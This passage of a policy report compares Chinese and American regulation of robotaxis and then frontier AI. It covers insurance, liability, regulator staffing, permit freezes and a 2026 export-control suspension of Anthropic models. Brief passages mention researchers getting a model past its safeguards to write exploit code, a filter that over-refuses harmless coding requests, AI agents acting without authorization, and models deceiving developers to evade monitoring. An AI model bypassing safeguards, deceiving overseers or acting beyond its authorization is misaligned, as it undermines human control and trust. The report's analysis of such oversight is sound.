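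China's 5 million yuan insurance requirement applies to both the road trials and the national pilots for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that began in late 2023, according to The Paper's *道交法修订设“自动驾驶”专章* (2026). Article 99 of the draft law would extend compulsory insurance to automated cars generally and leave the details to the State Council. If the State Council copied today's compulsory limits, most of the protection would still come from commercial policies, which the draft only encourages companies and owners to buy.

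The existing policies also assume a driver. Third-party cover protects people outside the car, but Zhou Yanfang, a researcher at the insurer China Pacific, points out that the system can also harm someone sitting in the driver's seat while it drives. Insurers have not settled whether compulsory cover should include that person. Beijing has gone furthest in adapting. In March 2026 it began developing a commercial policy for cars from Level 2 to Level 4, which builds on its existing electric-vehicle policies and adds cover for certain automated-driving situations and for damage to software and hardware. The city's financial regulator has warned buyers that the policy does not replace anyone's legal liability.

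Pricing the insurance is the harder problem. Zhou says insurers have few crashes to learn from, and those involving automated driving often end in disputes whose data never reaches them. Cui expects owners to buy policies for the times when they drive, and manufacturers to buy policies for the times when the system drives. Yu Qian, who founded the Chinese driving-software company QCraft, expects automated driving to cost at least 50% less to insure than human driving. Waymo's low rate of liability claims makes that plausible for the best fleets. A new entrant with 20 cars has no such record, so its insurer would have to guess how risky its cars are.

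### A broken leg in Shenzhen and in San Francisco

Suppose a driverless taxi in Shenzhen hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk and breaks her leg. Her treatment costs 70,000 yuan, and lost pay and home care come to 50,000 more. The compulsory insurer pays first, covering 18,000 yuan of the treatment, which is the limit, and the full 50,000 for lost pay and care, which fall under a separate limit of 180,000. The operator and its liability insurer pay the remaining 52,000 yuan.

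She has to prove the collision, her injuries and her costs, and the operator has to prove any fault on her part. Suppose it could show that she had run out against the light and that the car was not at fault. The compulsory insurer's limits would then fall to a tenth, so she would get 19,800 yuan from the insurer, and the operator would owe at most 10% of the remaining 100,200. In total she would collect less than 30,000 yuan of her 120,000. The finding of fault, which the traffic police normally make, can therefore change what she receives by about 90,000 yuan.

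The police ordinarily issue that finding within ten days of examining the scene, but it can take two months or more if they send the car's data to a laboratory. If she disputes the finding, she can sue and ask the judge to order the operator to produce the car's records. She should not wait, because the car is required to keep its recording for only 30 days. A Chinese court is supposed to decide a simple case in three months and an ordinary one in six, not counting time for expert examinations. She would probably have her money within a year. Any dispute between the operator and the software company comes afterward and does not involve her.

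In San Francisco, nobody is required to pay up front when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Her health insurer, if she has one, pays the hospital and may later reclaim the money from her settlement. Suppose her medical bills and lost wages come to $150,000. She writes to the robotaxi company, which will often offer to settle because it doesn't want a jury to see video of the crash. If the offer is too low, she has two years from the crash to sue.

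She then has to prove that the car drove carelessly or that its design caused the injury. The company may argue that she stepped out late, and if a jury assigned her 20% of the blame, her $150,000 would fall to $120,000. A lawyer working for a share of the award would typically take a third or more. But California juries can award large sums for pain and suffering, so her total could be many times what she would get in Shenzhen.

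Her evidence would also eventually be better. She can get the police report and the company's federal crash report. Once she has sued, her lawyers can demand the video, the logs and the company's internal emails, and question its engineers under oath. But a case that goes to trial commonly takes two years or more, and the judge will probably order her lawyers to keep the company's technical documents confidential.

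So the pedestrian in Shenzhen can expect a smaller sum sooner, with less to prove, while the one in San Francisco could get much more money and find out exactly what went wrong if she can keep pursuing her claim for long enough.

### Clear rules and lawsuits

A common view is that China handles harm from driverless cars better because it writes the rules before a crash, while the United States waits for someone to sue. This view has considerable merit. A victim should not have to find out which of three companies wrote the faulty code before anyone pays for her operation. Police need to know whom to penalize, and insurers can charge less when they know who is liable.

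A rule written early can be clear and still be wrong. Shenzhen's 2022 rules clearly made the person sitting in a self-driving car pay for the car's mistakes, and the city took four years to change that for Level 4 cars. China's rules are also clearest on who takes a 200-yuan traffic fine, where the least money is at stake. The Supreme People's Court chose, much as an American court would, to wait for cases before settling who finally bears the loss when software and remote staff both fail.

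Defenders of litigation reply that lawsuits reveal facts that no legislature could have anticipated and punish companies in proportion to the harm. The Miami verdict supports both claims. Most robotaxi cases, though, have ended in private settlements, which compensate the victim but give the rest of the industry very little information. Other companies could see from Cruise's payment what dragging a pedestrian might cost, but the public learned how the accident happened from the regulators' orders and later investigations.

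Paying the victim and finding the cause can be handled separately, so each country could adopt the part it lacks from the other. California could require a robotaxi company to cover an injured pedestrian's medical costs immediately, up to a fixed sum and regardless of fault, while keeping discovery and jury trials. Chinese courts can now order that the data be produced, and they could publish what it showed.

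## Whether regulators have the staff, expertise and independence the job needs

California officials can now demand a safety case from a robotaxi company, and Shanghai officials can track a test car's position and speed as it drives. These powers are of little use unless the officials understand the information they receive and are free to act on it. NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff after the change of administration in 2025. Chinese cities publish almost nothing about the people who review applications, and some cities own the companies they license or try to attract them.

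### NHTSA after the cuts

The figures below come from NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 782 | 590 | 544 |
| Staff on the main vehicle safety account | 484 | 390 | 368 |
| Money for rulemaking programs | $21.2 million | $17.3 million | Not itemized |
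| Money for enforcement programs | $19.3 million | $15.7 million | Not itemized |

The further drop planned for 2027 would come from moving 59 positions to the Secretary of Transportation's office, which is taking over information technology, procurement and personnel. The rest of the agency would grow by 13 positions. The earlier fall from 782 to 590 was a real loss of staff, and it reversed recent growth. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* reports that NHTSA had expanded from around 600 people to around 800 under President Biden. The agency is now roughly back to its old size, but Waymo alone has thousands of driverless cars on the road.

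NHTSA had set up its automated-vehicle team of about seven people during that expansion, and several were still on probation when the government began dismissing probationary employees in February 2025. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the office would fit in a McDonald's, as reported in Transportation Today's *Congress members warn 'gutting' NHTSA puts Americans at risk*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, said at the same hearing that the office had only four people at one point in 2025, according to the committee's *Cantwell Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*.

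An automation office of four people cannot write a national test of driving competence, defend it in court and check companies' evidence against it. In California, a single safety case must cover at least 14 areas. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had cut no safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which is hard to reconcile with an office that small. He may have been thinking of air traffic controllers, whom the department was trying to hire.

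The Office of Automation Safety's instructions matter as well as its size. In the budget request, NHTSA gives the office the task of removing unnecessary regulatory barriers. NHTSA also expects that, once it has updated its old standards, companies may no longer need individual exemptions for cars without manual controls. That would free staff from slow paperwork but would not help them judge whether a car can drive itself.

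Some of these weaknesses are older than the cuts. Government auditors who sampled NHTSA's investigations from 2018 to 2021 found that the agency routinely finished them late and documented them inconsistently, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*. In December 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the transportation department had not fully assessed whether its staff had the skills to oversee automation. GAO was still asking for a comprehensive plan for the department's work on automated vehicles in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to Duffy. NHTSA also had no Senate-confirmed head from January 2017 to September 2025, except for less than four months in 2022.

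Cantwell said that NHTSA opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. A smaller staff is the obvious explanation, though one year's count could fall for several reasons. Recalls are the main federal remedy for faulty driving software, so fewer investigations mean that more faults will go unaddressed until a company reports them.

### Tesla and the agency that investigates it

In early 2025 Elon Musk ran Tesla and also led DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team. Condon (2025) reported in *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* that DOGE was eliminating jobs at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees Tesla. NHTSA, which had eight active investigations involving Tesla at the time, confirmed that it had laid off 4% of its staff, according to Laing (2025) in *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*.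 A former senior NHTSA official told the Financial Times that there was "a clear conflict of interest" in giving someone with a business interest influence over the agency (quoted in ZME Science, *Musk's DOGE fires federal office that regulates Tesla's self-driving cars*).

There are three replies to this charge. The dismissals fell on probationary employees across the government, including at the Federal Aviation Administration, so the automation team could lose people without being singled out. President Trump and Musk had also pledged that Musk would stay out of decisions that conflicted with his businesses. It is also unclear whether Tesla gained. One Tesla manager called the cuts "sheer madness" and thought the company should be lobbying for more staff at NHTSA, presumably because a small office is slow to approve unusual cars such as Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or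 pedals.

NHTSA does not appear to have protected Tesla since then. Jonathan Morrison, the nominee to lead it, told the Senate in July 2025 that the agency "cannot sit back and wait for problems to arise" (Carrier Management, 2025). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, expected the opposite, because the agency had halted investigations and weakened standards during Morrison's earlier time there (Insurance Journal, 2025). In July 2026 the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). In September, federal officials opened an investigation into the Cybercab (NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*, 2026).

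An open investigation does not oblige NHTSA to act. Closing the Cybercab case without explanation would strengthen the suspicion of favoritism, while a recall would weaken it. No published evidence shows that Musk chose which NHTSA staff to dismiss. But there was a conflict of interest whatever his intentions, because investigators with open cases on Tesla knew that its chief executive had a say in whether they kept their jobs.

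### Two permit actions in California

The California Assembly's June 2026 hearing paper counts only two actions by the Department of Motor Vehicles against automated-vehicle companies since it began authorizing them. Two is really the number of companies the department acted against. Pony.ai alone lost its permission twice, the second time after letting people with safety violations work as test drivers, and regained it both times. The paper also doesn't count the department's agreement with Cruise to halve its fleet. Even with these included, that is very little enforcement for a program in which 58 companies once held permits to test with a driver.

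A low count could mean that the cars rarely misbehaved, that the department's only penalties were too drastic to use, or that it did not know what was happening. Waymo's good crash record gives some support to the first explanation. But the department heard of stuck cars only from social media and the news and had no penalty milder than suspension, so its inaction is weak evidence that the cars drove well.

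The next few years will be more informative, because the department can now impose partial restrictions and companies must report stuck cars. If it receives several hundred such reports in 2027 and restricts no company, it will no longer be able to blame a lack of regulatory tools. The remaining explanations would be too few staff, too little expertise or too little willingness to act.

Outsiders cannot easily check the staffing explanation, because neither the department nor the California Public Utilities Commission appears to publish how many people it has working on driverless cars. The department serves more than 31 million drivers and cardholders and registers more than 36 million vehicles, according to the State of California's *California State Budget*, so a team that supervises 36 permit holders would be hard to find in its accounts. Public documents also don't show how many people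 will read the new safety cases.

### Federal override of state rules

If the SELF DRIVE Act passed, much of the work would move from the states to NHTSA. States could not block the manufacture or sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had the required federal safety case, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. They would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and injured people could still sue. California's deployment permit governs driving, not sales, so lawyers would probably argue over whether the Act overrode it.

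The bill's effect on data is clearer. A draft would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national repository that state and local agencies could consult, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Those agencies could no longer require crash reports that the repository already covered. This would remove most of the protection that California gained by writing its own crash-reporting rule. The state might still be able to require reports of stalled taxis, since a stall is not a crash.

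Supporters of an override cite competition with China and the cost of complying with many sets of rules. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, complained of a "confusing patchwork of state regulations" (Fong's office, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas told the February hearing that the lack of a clear federal framework was itself a safety risk (Eno Center for Transportation, *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*). At that hearing, Jeff Farrah of the industry's trade association asked senators to put a framework into this year's transportation package (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). An industry group that represents Waymo had pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act against resistance from unions (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

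People describe the truck provisions in that package very differently. Jacobin, a left-wing magazine, says in *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) that they result from months of industry lobbying and would stop states from setting safety standards for driverless trucks and buses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls them a shift from a patchwork to a cohesive federal framework. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* more cautiously says the bill would potentially override at least some state and local rules.

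Regulators also face lobbying from outside the industry. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, an opinion column by Carney (2026), argues that the obstacle to safer cars is lawyers who earn their living from crashes. Both the lawyers and the industry have money at stake, which doesn't settle whether the cars are safe. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city has raised complaints there about Waymo, including traffic jams on July 4. The city had already lost the argument before the state's commission.

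Cantwell's position is the most useful here because she wants a strong federal role but doubts that NHTSA can fill it. A single national review would be better than fifty state reviews if it were a real review. With the staff NHTSA has had since 2025, a federal override of state rules would more likely replace California's examination of a safety case with a document that few federal officials had time to read. Congress could avoid this by delaying any override until NHTSA had enough staff to apply a federal standard.

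### Chinese cities as licensors, promoters and owners

Chinese cities that license robotaxis often have a financial interest in the companies. Shanghai's government owns the carmaker SAIC, which received one of the driverless permits the city issued in July 2024. The city also owns the Jinjiang group, whose taxi firm is Pony.ai's partner. Guangzhou licenses both Pony.ai and WeRide, and its government controls GAC, a carmaker that has invested in both companies and builds robotaxis for Pony.ai.

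A Shanghai official who suspended SAIC's cars would reduce the value of the city's own company, and the public would have no record showing whether that had influenced a decision. Ownership does not prove favoritism, though. Shanghai gave permits to Baidu on the same day as SAIC, and its limit of 30 additional cars at a time also applies to state-owned firms.

A second motive is prestige, with some cities competing for symbolic leadership in driverless cars, according to The Wire China. A standby driver on an automated bus in Luohu, a district of Shenzhen, told the magazine that the service existed to present the district as a technology hub. He doubted that it could run commercially within five to ten years. One of his passengers, traveling with a small child, assumed that government approval guaranteed the bus was safe.

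Competition can also make cities more careful. After Hello's robotaxi ran over two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, enthusiasm cooled in smaller cities, according to Yang Yongping of the research firm EqualOcean, who expected local governments to become choosier about their partners. Shenzhen, however, kept preparing to issue more permits, even though the ministries could stop it from issuing them. It passed the amendment that Trivium China describes on May 25, 2026, less than four weeks after Bloomberg reported the nationwide permit freeze, and Pingshan's rules for driverless pilots took effect three days later.

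Outside laboratories could in principle make up for a city's divided interests, but their independence is also limited. The China Automotive Technology and Research Center, a state-owned company in Tianjin, runs the secretariat of the committee that drafts national vehicle standards. It also sells testing and consulting services to carmakers. An institute in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting its customers and little reason to point out that a standard it helped write is too easy to pass. Outside testing is still a check that Texas and Arizona lack, since companies there vouch for their own cars.

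The ministries can make every city stop and review its program, but ensuring an honest review is harder. According to The Star, they asked local governments for a full self-review after the Wuhan stall. This left city officials to report on weaknesses in programs they had promoted.

### What trials in chosen cities can teach

China's central government relies on city trials to develop national policy. Heilmann, who called this system "experimentation under hierarchy", found that it had worked much better for economic reforms, from which local officials stood to gain, than for social goods. Road safety is more like a social good, because mayors get less credit for preventing crashes than for attracting a new industry.

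*Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), by Shaoda Wang and David Yang, covers 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% of them were held in places richer than the rest of the country. Local politicians with a chance of promotion also spent more on making the experiments succeed, and other places did not repeat that effort when the policy went national. The central government did not fully correct for either problem, so it tended to overestimate how well the policies worked.

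The study does not cover robotaxis, but the pattern fits them closely. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou are among China's richest cities and can afford good roads, well-staffed traffic police and roadside equipment that helps a car detect what is around a corner. The ministries may therefore learn little from a successful trial in Pudong about how the cars would perform in a smaller city with faded lane markings. It would be useful to compare crash rates in first-tier cities with those in places like Zhuzhou, but the ministries would need to collect, and preferably publish, those rates using a common definition.

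### Taxi drivers, unions and the freeze of 2024

China has nearly 1.4 million taxis, many with more than one driver, and over 7 million ride-hailing drivers. In 2024 Baidu priced Apollo Go rides in Wuhan below what human drivers charged. A Wuhan taxi company complained in a public letter that the technology was starving people at the bottom of society, and residents protested. The city reduced its support, which slowed Apollo Go's expansion there. Regulators then froze approvals for several months from late 2024 "to calm public sentiment", according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, and resumed them in early 2025.

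In 2024 the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits because drivers feared for their jobs, with no sign that the cars had become more dangerous. In 2026 it froze permits again after a technical failure, when, according to Bloomberg, it was also worried about public anger over jobs lost to AI. Officials published no reasons either time. The freezes therefore show that the government can stop an industry, but do not by themselves show that it was regulating safety.

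The pressure may ease over time. Goldman Sachs expects some four million Chinese drivers to retire by 2035, and robotaxis could replace some of them. Apollo Go says its fleet complements existing transport and that it gives drivers priority for new jobs such as monitoring the cars.

American drivers have unions, which have mostly asked legislatures to keep a person in the vehicle. In 2023 and 2024 California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills to require a trained human aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025 Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance to require a human safety operator in driverless cars. Driverless trucks have met public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular service, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

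A newer California bill, SB 1246, would require the remote staff who support driverless cars to be in the United States and hold a California driver's license. The Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed that these workers may currently hold a foreign license, so companies can put them abroad. An early version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars, the same as Shanghai's loosest ratio. A later version relaxed this to one for every five, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and would require a technician to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. With one worker for every five cars, a fleet of 1,000 would need 200 remote workers on duty, compared with about 23 at Waymo's current ratio.

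The technician rule deals with a proven problem, since cars have blocked streets while police and fire crews waited for help. The staffing ratio is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because safety depends on how quickly someone answers when many cars need help at once. Protecting jobs is also a legitimate reason for a law, though, and in California the debate is public, so voters can read the bill, the analysis and the governor's veto message. Chinese taxi drivers won a pause of several months in 2024, more than the Teamsters got from two bills, but the government published no decision that anyone could later hold it to.

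### Rival readings of the record

Gioino presents China as the country that can act, contrasting its nationwide suspension with American robotaxis that drive into crime scenes. Much supports this view. Companies enter the market in stages, regulators receive live data, and the central government can halt expansion everywhere at once. Yang of EqualOcean similarly describes officials as building a flexible framework for an orderly rollout.

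A sweeping halt may reflect a government's weak control over its local officials. In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), the political scientist Denise van der Kamp uses case studies and statistical evidence to examine China's campaigns against pollution, in which officials closed whole groups of factories. Van der Kamp argues that the closures frightened local bureaucrats into obeying central orders, because the central government could not get them to enforce ordinary standards day to day. Air quality improved in almost all Chinese cities, but the campaigns did great social and economic harm. The permit freeze looks similar, since it applied to every company and made city officials take safety seriously for a few months. Evidence of targeted action, such as a city using its live data to restrict one company before a failure made the news, would count against van der Kamp's reading.

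Steven Shladover, the Berkeley engineer who compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates, has worked with California's regulators and is skeptical of the Chinese companies that tested there. He told The Wire China that their data "did not inspire confidence about safety", and recalled one company making its car drive aggressively to impress investors. His criticism is of companies and their work some years ago. Combined with Wang and Yang's findings, the cities' shareholdings and the lack of an official report on the Wuhan stall, it suggests a problem with the Chinese system, in which officials who want the industry to succeed are judging it and nobody outside can check their work. Published crash rates by company would weaken this reading considerably, as would an official report on the Wuhan stall or a case in which a city suspended a firm that it owned.

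Many people agree that the American system is fragmented and late, but they want opposite remedies. Cantwell and Smith want a better-staffed federal regulator, while Cruz and Fong want the federal government to override state rules. The evidence that the system is late is strong, since there is still no federal test of driving competence. The complaint about fragmentation is weaker, because state authority let California write emergency-response rules after the problems in San Francisco without waiting for Congress. Criticism of the system would be much weaker if NHTSA issued its promised standard soon and had the staff to apply it.

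Those who trust the American system to correct itself rely on its later stages, such as investigations, recalls and prosecutions. NHTSA describes its approach as fewer barriers combined with strong enforcement, and Cruz credits Texas's light rules with making innovation possible. Cruise is their best example: a regulator published its reasons, prosecutors charged the company, the injured woman received a settlement, and Waymo kept operating. The weakest point in their argument is that each correction needs someone with the time to make it. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after an update meant to prevent it, and NHTSA was already finishing investigations late when it had more staff. The case for self-correction will be hard to maintain if the number of recall investigations keeps falling while driverless mileage rises, and the same faults return after recalls.

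## What robotaxi licensing can and cannot show about oversight of frontier AI

The governments that license robotaxis also oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. China requires a company to pass a security review before it offers the public a service based on such a model. The United States has no such requirement, but in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic, a leading American developer, to switch off its two newest models for every customer three days after releasing them. A forecast based on the American record on driverless cars would have missed this order.

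### China: a review before a public service opens

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which include almost any public chatbot, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The word "filing" understates the procedure, as "confirming" a safety declaration does in Pingshan. The regulator's provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, the national office reviews the result, and companies generally wait for approval before they launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, and hundreds more have since.

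The assessment mainly concerns the text a model produces. A technical document of February 2024 requires the provider to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of personal rights. A recommended national standard on the same subject has applied since November 2025. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put their own questions to the models, many of them about politics.

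A pass mark of 90% is reasonable for rude or false answers, which usually do limited harm individually, but absurd for instructions on making a biological weapon, where even one useful answer is too many. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but it is guidance and sets no test that a company must pass.

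The regulator keeps its powers after a service launches. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service, make the company explain its training data and algorithm, and suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation. Later rules have mostly added duties of the same kind. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but creates no new permit.

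These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. So a company apparently needs no approval under the measures to train a powerful model, use it internally, or publish its weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run a copy. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights.

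### The United States: state reports and voluntary federal tests

California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

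California's motor vehicle department can refuse a robotaxi company a permit, but no state official can block the release of a frontier model. The same state, with the same politics, is stricter with robotaxis than with frontier models.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition excludes most near misses. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Shanghai's draft rules, by comparison, would have cars upload data whenever they came close to hitting something. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 according to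 the National Law Review.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment's text, from the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement resembles a Texas robotaxi authorization more than a California permit, because the law requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts, though officials may request more. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the rule applies.

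Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with developers. Its tests concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directed agencies to design another voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use it to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

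The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of these tests and may never learn the results. Because the threshold is secret, AI developers cannot prepare for it the way carmakers can prepare for China's published national standard for driving systems.

The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

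Two drafts in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and quotes a safety group that thinks it does too little about advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators also want to override state laws, but would in exchange impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law.

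### The order that stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

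The directive used export controls, under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that build such a model into their own tools might also have to control access.

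Ten days earlier, the White House order had stated that its section on frontier models authorized no mandatory licensing. But that clause limits only its own section, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other law. The department could therefore still halt a release by a developer that takes part in the voluntary system.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon had shared the findings with Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with officials on the day of the order, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and also makes its own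 models, so its interests were mixed. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Jassy had raised concerns about frontier models in general, not Anthropic's in particular.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had just lost its main product for more than two weeks, so it is not a neutral source. But it names the models, and it says that CAISI's researchers, who work for the department that sent the letter, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government does not appear to have published a competing account.

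Officials still had a reason to act before they were sure. If the bypass had unlocked all of the model's hacking ability, a week of investigation would have given attackers a week to use it. But the need for speed doesn't explain why officials kept their reasons private after the danger had passed, and other developers still don't know what kind of bypass would lead to a similar letter.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). "Approve" is the language of licensing, but no statute had created a license. Fortune (2026) describes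 the aim as "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer test than safety. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Liability and staff

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Check before release | Security assessment and filing for public services, mainly about content | No compulsory check; voluntary federal tests for hacking and weapons risks |
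| Data | Inspections, and explanations of training data and algorithms on request | Published frameworks; incident reports to California and, from January 2027, New York |
| Power to stop | The internet regulator can suspend a public service | No general power; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |
| Liability | Mostly depends on fault | State negligence and product liability law, plus state fines |
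| Staff | The internet regulator and its provincial offices | CAISI, the National Security Agency and small state offices |

In China, people injured by a chatbot generally have to show fault, which puts them in a weaker legal position than people injured by a taxi. US courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide, but the case later settled. The New York act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, and only the attorney general can seek fines under California's law.

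California sends its incident reports to Cal OES, an office best known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, which explains the law's duties on the web page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's office should have steadier funds, because large developers must cover its costs. The main federal expertise is in CAISI and the intelligence agencies, and even they depend on the companies. In the settlement of the Fable dispute, Anthropic offered government testers its own technical staff and a significant allocation of computing power. Such tests are expensive, so the offer is useful, but it leaves the testers working partly with equipment from the company they are testing.

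### What the road record predicts correctly

No published study appears to use robotaxi permits as evidence of how either country will govern frontier AI. The link is this report's own inference from a few incidents in the two countries.

The comparison between robotaxis and frontier AI has some support. In both fields, China tends to give permission in stages, through a local office and then a national one, while the United States tends to let companies proceed and then rely on reports, attorneys general and lawsuits. In both countries, the officials who supervise these technologies belong to governments that badly want them to succeed, and the authorities learn much of what they know from the companies.

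This went wrong after Cruise's crash, when California's regulators spent days without the full video. A similar problem has appeared with AI models. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into a hack involving OpenAI that a policy advocate described as a loss-of-control incident. Members of Congress had little success getting key records from the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then publicized other cases in which AI agents acted without authorization. These voluntary disclosures are welcome, but outsiders cannot tell what the companies left out.

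In June 2026 the US federal government halted an AI product worldwide within hours, through a letter that gave no specific reason, and ended the halt through private talks. The robotaxi record would have suggested slower, public action, one state at a time. The halt looks far more like China's freeze on robotaxi permits than California's suspension of Cruise. The difference probably comes from the law available and the involvement of security officials, who see a model that can break into computers as their responsibility. Since the same government can regulate robotaxis openly and AI models in secret, knowing the country is not enough to predict its response.

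China's record has a similar gap. The ministries can stop new robotaxi permits, and the internet regulator can suspend a chatbot, but the rules do not yet show what China would do about a dangerous model whose weights a Chinese company had already published.

### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that software replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, that its failures are hard to predict, and that maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it. These lessons are about the technology and are much less helpful for judging which government would regulate it well.

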